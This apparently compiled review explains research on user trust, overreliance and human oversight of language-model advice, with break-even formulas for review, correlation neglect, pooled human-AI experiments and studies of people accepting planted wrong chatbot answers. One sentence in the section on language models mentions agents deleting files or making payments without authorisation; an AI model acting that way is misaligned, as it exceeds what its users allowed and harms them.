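# User trust and oversight when language models make consequential decisions for people

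## Trust, reliance and oversight: the terms and the measures

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to write an answer to whatever a person types. People ask these models about symptoms, contracts, savings and job applications. Some models also work as agents, carrying out several steps on someone's behalf with tools, such as running commands or making purchases. Research on user trust and oversight studies when people accept a model's recommendations, when they override them, and whether human reviewers catch the model's mistakes. The field is much older than language models, and much of its vocabulary comes from work on pilots, plant operators and forecasters. Researchers have sometimes used the same word to mean different things.

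### One decision under three arrangements

A doctor must decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner to a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The drug lowers the risk of a stroke but raises the risk of serious bleeding. Suppose her hospital's language model has missed a line in the record showing that the patient takes a daily painkiller that also makes bleeding more likely. The model's text reads well and gives no hint of the gap. An error like this, in plausible output with no warning or visible breakdown, is a silent error.

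If the model only advises, the doctor reads its recommendation beside the record and writes the prescription herself. She has to form her own view of the case, and she may come across the painkiller while doing so. If the model proposes and a person approves, the doctor sees a finished prescription and a button to approve it. Approving is now easier than questioning the prescription, so she needs a reason to stop. If the model acts and a person supervises, an agent starts and adjusts prescriptions for the whole clinic while the doctor watches a log and can halt or reverse any change she sees there. By the time she reaches this patient's entry, the pharmacy may have handed over the tablets.

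*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" for any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, so the term covers all three arrangements. "Human in the loop" has a narrower meaning here: a person must review or approve a decision before it takes effect. The paper traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training.

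Other scales divide autonomy more finely, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank defined for remote undersea operation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role the user keeps: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their terms, the doctor who asks for advice is an operator and the doctor with the log is an observer. The doctor with the button is roughly an approver, although their approver hears from the agent only at certain risky points. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has little autonomy. A hospital could therefore use the same model in any of the three arrangements, and evidence that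 doctors notice its errors in one would have to be tested again in the others.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, trust is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do.

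To connect trust and reliance, Lee and See used a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step, and Lee and See list workload, the operator's confidence in their own skill, lack of time, and the effort of engaging the automation. So a doctor's trust can fall after a bad recommendation while her reliance stays the same, because forty prescriptions are waiting and checking each one would take the afternoon. Her trust can also rise without affecting her reliance if she is even more confident in her own judgement. And a hospital that moves from having the system give advice to having doctors approve its decisions may raise reliance without changing anyone's attitude, because accepting has become less work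 than refusing.

In Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the 1990s, eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time. Its users estimated about 82%, so if anything they underrated it. Yet on the six occasions when their other instruments contradicted the aid, they followed the aid 3.92 times on average, although they knew that those instruments were always accurate. The students gave their estimates after the session, so some of their scepticism may have developed too late to affect what they did. Even so, someone who had seen only the questionnaire would have misjudged how the students behaved.

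For present-day AI advice, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = .425 between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation. Self-reported reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which makes it a weak basis for predicting what any one user will do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) starts from the finding in earlier studies that people may also accept advice despite reservations about the system.

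Lee and See add two terms, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. For example, suppose a model is excellent on common drug doses but poor on rare interactions. A doctor who trusts it equally on both has low resolution, though her trust could still look well calibrated on average.

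### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Appropriate reliance is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting right output. The distinction between the two goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They wrote that disuse was commonly caused by false alarms.

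Automation bias is the tendency to adopt an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre, developed the idea in the 1990s. They divided the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects both experts and novices, and both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

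Experimenters can count instances of overreliance, and automation bias is one possible explanation for them. A doctor who checks the record carefully, finds no problem and accepts a model's wrong prescription has overrelied, but she has not shown automation bias. She needs better information, since she was already careful and more vigilance would do little.

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even where it outperforms the alternative, got its name from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, whose participants turned away from a statistical model once they had watched it forecast. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because an algorithm produced it. The name comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their first experiment people guessed a stranger's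 weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The measure was weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who changes an estimate from 143 to 153 after seeing advice of 163 has moved halfway to the advice, so the advice has a weight of 50%. Participants gave the same number an average weight of 45% when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people.

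The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between a model's forecasts and a human's, often their own, and the aversion appeared after they had seen the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues compared two outside advisers, an algorithm and a person, and the preference for the algorithm shrank when the alternative was the participant's own estimate or when the participant was an experienced forecaster. Logg and colleagues also object, fairly, that other researchers cite Dietvorst's 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, even though its participants mostly chose the algorithm if they had not seen it perform.

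### Four outcomes and four rates

For a yes-or-no decision, the advice is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. Each letter stands for the number of cases in its cell.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | A: appropriate reliance | B: underreliance (a false override) |
| **Advice is wrong** | C: overreliance | D: appropriate reliance (a caught error) |

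Four rates follow:

- acceptance of right advice = A ÷ (A + B)
- false override rate = B ÷ (A + B)
- acceptance of wrong advice = C ÷ (C + D)
- catch rate = D ÷ (C + D)

The two rates in each row add up to 100%, so readers can work out all the rates from a study that reports one per row. A study that reports only the share of correct final decisions, (A + D) divided by all cases, combines the rows, which can hide much of the information in them. Here are invented counts for 1,000 prescriptions.

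| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice caught | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 720 of 800 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 840 |
| Sixth month, same model | 780 of 800 (97.5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 840 |
| After an upgrade of the model | 810 of 900 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 840 |

Accuracy stays at 84% throughout. Between the first month and the sixth, the doctors only became more willing to accept recommendations. They caught 60 fewer errors but accepted 60 correct recommendations that they would earlier have rejected, so accuracy did not change. The number of wrong prescriptions they let through rose from 80 to 140. If a wrong prescription causes a bleed and a false override leads only to a phone call, the clinic has become more dangerous at the same accuracy. In the last row, the upgraded model alone would have been right 900 times, so the doctors' review now results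 in 60 fewer correct decisions. A break-even formula can show how good a reviewer must be to avoid this.

Real data show the same pattern. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without it (88.67 against 83.68), but they were much less vigilant. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students who had no aid and kept watching the gauges missed an average of 0.18.

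A combined score for appropriate reliance, which counts A and D together, has the same weakness. When a system is usually right, making people more compliant raises the score in many cases and lowers it in few. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the rows separately. Adding explanations raised its combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad. Breaking the advice into its component parts, however, came with a measurable drop in how often participants overrode wrong advice.

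Counting acceptances can overstate reliance. A doctor who had already decided on the blood thinner and then reads a recommendation for it has agreed with the model without relying on it. Researchers therefore often record a first answer before showing the advice, and count how often people switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes two that use the first answer. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which users switched when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which users kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. However, answering first is itself a way of making people think (the literature calls such steps cognitive forcing), so the measurement may improve the behaviour under study.

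### What language models changed

Skitka's aid could announce a handful of events, and each announcement was either right or wrong. A language model asked about the blood thinner may return five paragraphs that give the right drug and dose but describe the bleeding risk incompletely and include a nonexistent trial among their citations. The four-outcome table then applies to each claim separately, but a single "accept" covers all of them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a user may accept one part of an answer and reject another. They add that over a long conversation the model can shape how the user frames the question, which a count of accepted recommendations would miss. Advice on a career or a marriage may have no right answer with which to fill in the table's rows. The researchers suggest measuring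 outcomes for the user instead, such as whether they reached their goal, weeks later if necessary.

The way models write also makes it harder for users to judge accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so hesitation, a cue people use with human advisers, is missing or misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

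Users also cannot see a model's error rate. A student in the cockpit could in principle have learned that the aid failed about six times in a hundred. A general-purpose model has no single error rate, because its accuracy varies with the subject and the wording and can shift when the developer replaces the model. This makes high resolution, in Lee and See's sense, very hard to achieve. Better models would make fewer errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining ones to be harder to spot because the output around them is more convincing. Their argument has not yet been backed by measurement, but the arithmetic of rare errors makes it hard to dismiss.

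Finally, models can act as agents, which may delete files or make payments without authorisation. People then have to catch a mistake before the action does damage, but Mitchell and colleagues describe intermediate steps that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The obvious safeguard is an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one proposed action. Repeated prompts, however, cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action when agents take long series of actions. It recommends approval checkpoints chosen by the risk and reversibility of the action, together with "on-the-loop" monitoring, as in the example of the doctor and her log.

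### What each kind of evidence can show

Only some methods can fill in the whole table. In a controlled experiment, researchers plant the errors, so they know which advice was wrong. They can also assign people at random to different interfaces to find out what caused a difference. But planted errors tend to be more frequent than errors in daily use, and participants usually have little to lose, as with Skitka's students, who took part for course credit. Researchers can use theory to work out what must follow if reviewers and models have certain error rates, but they need other methods to find those rates.

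Usage records cover people doing real work, in numbers that no laboratory could match. They usually show whether people accepted each output but not whether it was correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that an approval log recording only "accept" or "reject" can't distinguish a careful review from a rubber stamp. Surveys measure trust directly and reach people whom experiments don't recruit, but they record only what respondents say about their own checking. Case reports can trace one failure from the model's output to the harm and the organisation's response. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the uneventful decisions and errors that no one noticed never become cases. Laws, company policies and developers' instructions to their models establish who has a duty to review what, but other kinds of evidence are needed to show whether that reviewer would have caught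 an error.

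## When human review improves a decision: theory and pooled results

A doctor who reviews a model's prescriptions can correct errors but can also introduce new ones. Her review raises accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, and a short formula gives the point where the two are equal.

### The break-even formula

Suppose the model is right with probability *a*. The reviewer turns right answers into wrong ones at rate *f* and wrong answers into right ones at rate *r*. Then

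joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

The first term covers the right answers that the reviewer keeps, and the second covers the wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. In a yes-or-no decision, *f* is the false override rate and *r* is the catch rate. With more than two options, *r* can be lower than the catch rate, because a doctor may notice that a dose is wrong but choose another wrong dose.

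The model alone would have been right with probability *a*, so review helps only if the gain, (1 − a)r, is larger than the loss, af. Rearranging gives

r/f > a/(1 − a)

If a model writes 1,000 prescriptions and gets 900 right, a doctor with *f* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.30 spoils 45 of the right ones and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Joint accuracy is 0.885, which is 15 fewer right prescriptions than if she had approved them all unread. At the same *f*, she would have to correct more than 45% of the errors to improve accuracy. This doctor isn't careless, since she corrects wrong prescriptions at six times the rate she spoils right ones. But that ratio would have to exceed nine, because the model writes nine right prescriptions for every wrong one.

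| Model's accuracy | Break-even ratio of r to f | Break-even r if f = 5% | Break-even f if r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 99 | none | 0.3% |

If a model gets 99% of 1,000 prescriptions right, a doctor who reviews them can correct at most ten errors. If she also makes 5% of the right prescriptions wrong, she adds about fifty errors and lowers accuracy even if she corrects all ten.

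The reviewer might ignore the model and work out each case herself. If her accuracy is *h* whether or not the model is right, then r = h and f = 1 − h, and the condition reduces to h > a, so redoing the work helps only when she is more accurate than the model. To be more accurate than both the model and herself working alone, she has to know which of the model's answers to keep.

The clinic can also make that choice for her by sending her only the doubtful cases. Suppose it can identify 150 doubtful prescriptions among the 1,000, and the model is right on only 60% of them. The break-even ratio for those cases is 1.5, and with the same *f* and *r*, the doctor spoils 4.5 right answers and repairs 18 wrong ones. The clinic's overall accuracy rises from 90% to about 91.4%. This depends on finding the doubtful cases, which is hard when the errors come with no warning sign.

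### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. Let *L* be the average harm of the errors that the reviewer repairs, and *K* the average harm of the errors that she introduces. Review then reduces harm if

(1 − a) × r × L > a × f × K

For the doctor with f = 0.05 and r = 0.30, reviewing the 90% model's decisions is worthwhile when *L* is more than 1.5 times *K*. For the 99% model, *L* must be more than 16.5 times *K*. A serious bleed is easily that much worse than a needless call to the pharmacy, so a hospital could reasonably keep a reviewer who makes its decisions less accurate overall.

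*L* in the formula covers only the errors the doctor actually repairs, so if she corrects trivial slips but misses drug interactions, the danger of those interactions does not increase *L*. *K* is small only if somebody can easily undo a mistaken override, for example because a rejected prescription goes to a pharmacist for a second look. If a mistaken override leaves a patient without protection against a stroke, *K* may be as large as *L*.

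### Why reviewers repair so few errors

Checking takes effort, and a reviewer has a reason to make that effort only if she expects it to prevent a loss greater than its cost:

chance of an error × chance that the check exposes it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose an error would create an hour of rework and complaints for the doctor, and a check would catch half of all errors. With the 90% model, checking one prescription saves her three minutes on average, so a two-minute check is worth doing. With the 99% model, it saves her 18 seconds, so she will sensibly skip it. The patient has far more than an hour at stake, but the doctor will weigh that only as much as her conscience or her employer makes her.

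Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested an account of this kind by changing the effort and rewards involved. When the task became harder to do alone, people used the AI's explanations and overrelied less than people who saw only its prediction. When the explanations became harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. A cash bonus for doing the task properly reduced overreliance. The researchers also measured how much money people would give up to avoid mental effort, and found that people would pay for an AI's help on harder tasks and for clearer explanations. So part of overreliance is a response to incentives, which an employer can change, whereas telling people to be careful leaves those incentives roughly the same.

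A reviewer who stops checking altogether doesn't make decisions worse either. Both *f* and *r* fall towards zero, and joint accuracy approaches the model's own accuracy. The clinic's figures would then look fine even though nobody is checking the model's decisions.

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if they are trying to find them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading prescriptions is a different task, but if the same effect holds there, a better model lowers *r* just as the break-even ratio rises.

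Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching because their attention fades when almost nothing happens. The operator also no longer practises the skills needed to take over, and conditions at that point are probably abnormal and therefore require more skill than usual. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would never have had that practice. She also argued that if an organisation gives a decision to a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for it, the human monitor has no sound basis for saying when the computer is wrong, however much they practise.

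If her argument is right, *r* should depend on knowledge that people acquired elsewhere. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that in skin-cancer diagnosis, non-experts deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. This fits her argument, but it doesn't show how long the clinicians' advantage would last after years of mostly approving the AI's diagnoses.

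### Correlation neglect

Agreement with the model can also mislead a reviewer. Suppose the doctor thinks the blood thinner is equally likely to be right or wrong for her patient. A test result then favours it at odds of 4 to 1, which raises her estimate to 80%. The model, given the same result, also estimates 80%. If she treats the model as an independent second opinion, she multiplies the odds to get 16 to 1, and her estimate rises to 94%. It should stay at 80%, because the model's answer added no new evidence. Counting shared evidence twice in this way is called correlation neglect. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's own account of recent work on the problem, gives the example of a radiologist who takes a wrong diagnosis as verified because the AI agrees.

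The underlying paper is by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They treat evidence as a set of cues and define overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already holds. A fully rational person would discount the shared part, and the pair would then be at least as accurate as either member alone. A person with complete correlation neglect decides by the sign of a simple sum:

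score = her evidence + trust × the AI's evidence

Evidence here is measured in log odds, so adding evidence means multiplying odds. A trust of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight. Kong and colleagues prove that, under this rule, an AI can make a person less accurate than she was alone if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2 and the AI is weak enough. For example, with 90% overlap and a trust of 1, the AI's evidence must be at least 80% as informative as hers before the pair beats her. Once it is about 7% more informative than hers, the AI alone beats the pair, so working together is best only in the narrow range between those two levels.

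Less trust can protect her because she gives less weight to the evidence that she is double-counting. At the same overlap, a trust of 0.5 lowers the first threshold from 80% to 60%. But she also makes less use of a strong AI. An earlier theory paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), separates two effects of overlap: the AI has less to add, and the neglectful person double-counts the evidence they share. Neglect does no harm when there is no overlap.

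For a person who is right 76% of the time alone, with 90% overlap and a trust of 1, the paper's accuracy formula gives a loss of at most about one percentage point, whatever the AI's capability. When the person's neglect is complete, the pair can be less accurate than the person or less accurate than the AI, but never less accurate than both. The theorem therefore doesn't support the stronger claim, in WebWire's copy of *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, that heavy neglect and overlap make the team worse than either member alone. Neglect may do more harm by distorting a person's confidence than by changing their decision. The doctor who went from 80% to 94% would have prescribed the drug either way, but at 80% she might have ordered another test.

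The paper's data also come from a setting where neglect could do little harm. Kong and colleagues reanalysed ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing a response from one of two models released in 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out complete neglect. The workers gave the AI's evidence about 28% of the weight that a rational person would. At that level of trust, even complete neglect would lower accuracy only if the overlap exceeded 86%.

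Undertrust was the larger problem with GPT-4o, which scored 88.4% alone, compared with 85.1% for the workers and GPT-4o together. The workers had followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that followed it in about 92% raised the combined score to 87.7%, but the same kind of rule slightly lowered the scores of pairs with Llama. Some of the measured undertrust may reflect the workers' lack of information. The researchers calculated the strength of the AI's evidence from how often it got each question right in up to fifty attempts, and the workers couldn't see that record.

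Professionals provide better evidence of neglect. A researcher on an experiment with chest X-rays told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that the professionals reading them gave the AI too little weight, and also treated its reading as independent of their own although both were based on the same image. When the AI was uncertain, access to it made them less accurate. Combining the judgements of people and models works much better when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes groups in which adding one AI to several human diagnosticians, or one human to several AIs, substantially improved the result. However, these groups pooled their judgements on written cases, and no member could override the rest.

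### The pooled experiments

Researchers measure how often people and AI do better together by comparing the pair with two baselines. The pair shows augmentation if it outperforms the person alone, and synergy if it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. In the worked example with the 90% model, the doctor is right 80% of the time alone and 88.5% of the time with the model, which is augmentation but not synergy.

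*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update released in October 2026, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first paper. Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

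| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 from 420 papers |
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, AI made people better at their tasks, but the human-AI pair still did worse than the better of the two alone. The two synergy figures are too imprecise to show that synergy has declined. The later figure uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because fewer than one in ten comparisons included the AI working alone. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20.

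Relative ability matters most. In the 2024 data, synergy was positive (0.46) where people were better than the AI and negative (−0.54) where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds, so the break-even ratio was also the same, about 2.7. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. To get from 73% to 90%, people must have repaired at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds, while on the reviews they spoiled more answers than they repaired. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In the update, AI helped people more where it was better than they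 were, as expected if they took at least some of its advice.

Division of labour, in which people and AI handle different parts of a task, was associated with higher augmentation and higher synergy in the 2026 analysis. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. In both analyses, division of labour differs from review because the person does part of the work and has no finished answer to approve.

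Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 pooled results but were associated with higher augmentation (the improvement over people working alone) in the 2026 results. The 2026 association is weaker support for explanations than it seems, because people also score higher if they simply agree more often with an AI that is better than they are.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe these 2026 comparisons as exploratory. They tested each factor separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and the factors overlap. Experiments that divided the labour may also have had different tasks or more skilled participants. Heterogeneity was above 92% for both outcomes, so nearly all the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average over studies that differ this much poorly predicts the result at any one hospital. For augmentation, smaller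 experiments also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it rechecked. Even so, as many as one in ten papers could contain errors, and the two models may miss the same ones. But the 2024 analysis found the same pattern before any of this automation was used, so extraction errors are unlikely to have produced it.

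### What negative synergy means for high-stakes review

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, so the result applies directly to advice that a person can overrule. Where the AI performed better than the person, accepting its answer would on average have scored better than leaving the decision to the person. A hospital can't defend its review step by showing that doctors do better with the model than without it, because doctors can improve with the model's help and still be less accurate than the model alone.

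These results don't justify removing the hospital's doctors. Unlike *L* and *K*, the pooled scores don't account for how much worse a fatal error is than a trivial one. The experimenters could score both parties on the same cases to see which was better, but a hospital has to decide beforehand, for patients who may differ from those in any test. Few of the experiments involved approving an agent's actions or halting it midway, so the average is weak evidence about those kinds of oversight. Malone told MIT Sloan that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson, and that organisations need to learn which forms of it work.

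To find out whether its own review helps, a hospital has to compare the decisions of the doctors alone, the model alone, and the two together. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) provides a statistical framework for that comparison. The difficult part is estimating *r*, the share of the model's errors that a doctor corrects. If the model is right 99% of the time, 1,000 reviewed prescriptions contain about ten errors, and a doctor who corrects three of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Waiting for more errors would take a long time, and someone would first have to find the ones the doctor missed. Planting known errors among the real cases is quicker, provided that someone removes them before they reach a patient.

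## Experiments with lay users who receive right and wrong advice

In a laboratory, researchers can plant errors in an AI's advice without putting a patient at risk. They decide for each question whether the AI will be right, show its answers to some participants, and give the same questions to others without AI. The group without AI serves as a baseline for measuring how much right advice raises accuracy and how much wrong advice lowers it.

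### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. They put a chatbot running GPT-4o beside each of seven such problems. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. Participants could consult or ignore the chatbot, and they typed in their own answers.

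Study 1 had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot. Study 3 repeated the design online and gave about half of its 450 participants immediate feedback and a bonus for accuracy.

| | Study 1 | Study 3, no bonus | Study 3, bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
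| Right advice accepted, if consulted | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice accepted, if consulted | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

The 80% acceptance of wrong advice in Study 1 overstates how far the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the tempting answer unaided. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems, although participants opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected accuracy only on the problems where participants opened it, accuracy on those problems fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So out of 100 consultations that returned a wrong answer, people accepted it about 80 times, but they would otherwise have answered correctly in only about 27 of those cases. The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points from right advice. The assumption is reasonable, since participants in Study 2 who rarely or never opened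 the chatbot did about as well as people without one.

The chatbot was right about half the time, so the group with access averaged about 51% accuracy, slightly better than the people working alone. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

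Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning. Nave gives using a calculator as an example of offloading in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Shaw and Nave's data covered 1,372 people, including an extra online sample. To separate surrender from offloading, they looked at the trials in which a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted accepting its answer as surrender (73.2% of these trials) and replacing it with the correct one as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, participants rejected the advice but still answered wrongly.

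These labels describe outcomes, and the researchers infer the thinking behind them. A participant who worked through the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered. Some individual differences support the researchers' interpretation. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test corrected the chatbot more often. People who reported more trust in AI accepted its errors more often, but they filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so their experience with the chatbot could have influenced their answers.

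### Time pressure, bonuses and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per problem. Shaw and Nave expected the deadline to increase reliance on the chatbot, but participants under time pressure opened it slightly less often (49.9% of trials, compared with 53.9% without the deadline) and accepted wrong advice about as often (72.3%, compared with 74.6%). Time pressure lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because a missed deadline counted as a wrong answer. In the pooled data, it mainly hurt people who rejected wrong advice. More of them failed to answer correctly, perhaps because they noticed a problem with the advice but had no time to work out what it was.

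The bonus in Study 3 was 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery per correct answer. The bonus and feedback after every problem together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also accepted right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

Participants who received the bonus and feedback still lost a lot of accuracy when the advice was wrong. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy without AI by about 22 points but accuracy under wrong advice by only 15, so the loss from wrong advice grew from about 12 points to 19. Accuracy without AI was measured on a single problem per person, so this growth may be noise, but there is no sign that the loss shrank. Shaw and Nave also did not test the bonus without the feedback. That matters because an employer can reward accuracy,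 but nobody can immediately tell a user that she has accepted an error that went undetected. A cash bonus reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos's experiments, which suggests that money alone has some effect.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored every answer as right or wrong, but outside the laboratory, someone who is unsure whether two medicines are safe together can also hold off and ask a pharmacist. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to hold off. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

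In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people who could consult it declined 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining.

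| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Declined, Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Declined, Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 2 asked for a confidence rating after each answer, which may have encouraged guessing and could explain why fewer people declined to answer. Study 3 dropped the rating and reminded participants of the payment rule at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do above many search results, and people declined to answer about as rarely as when they had to ask for the AI's answer.

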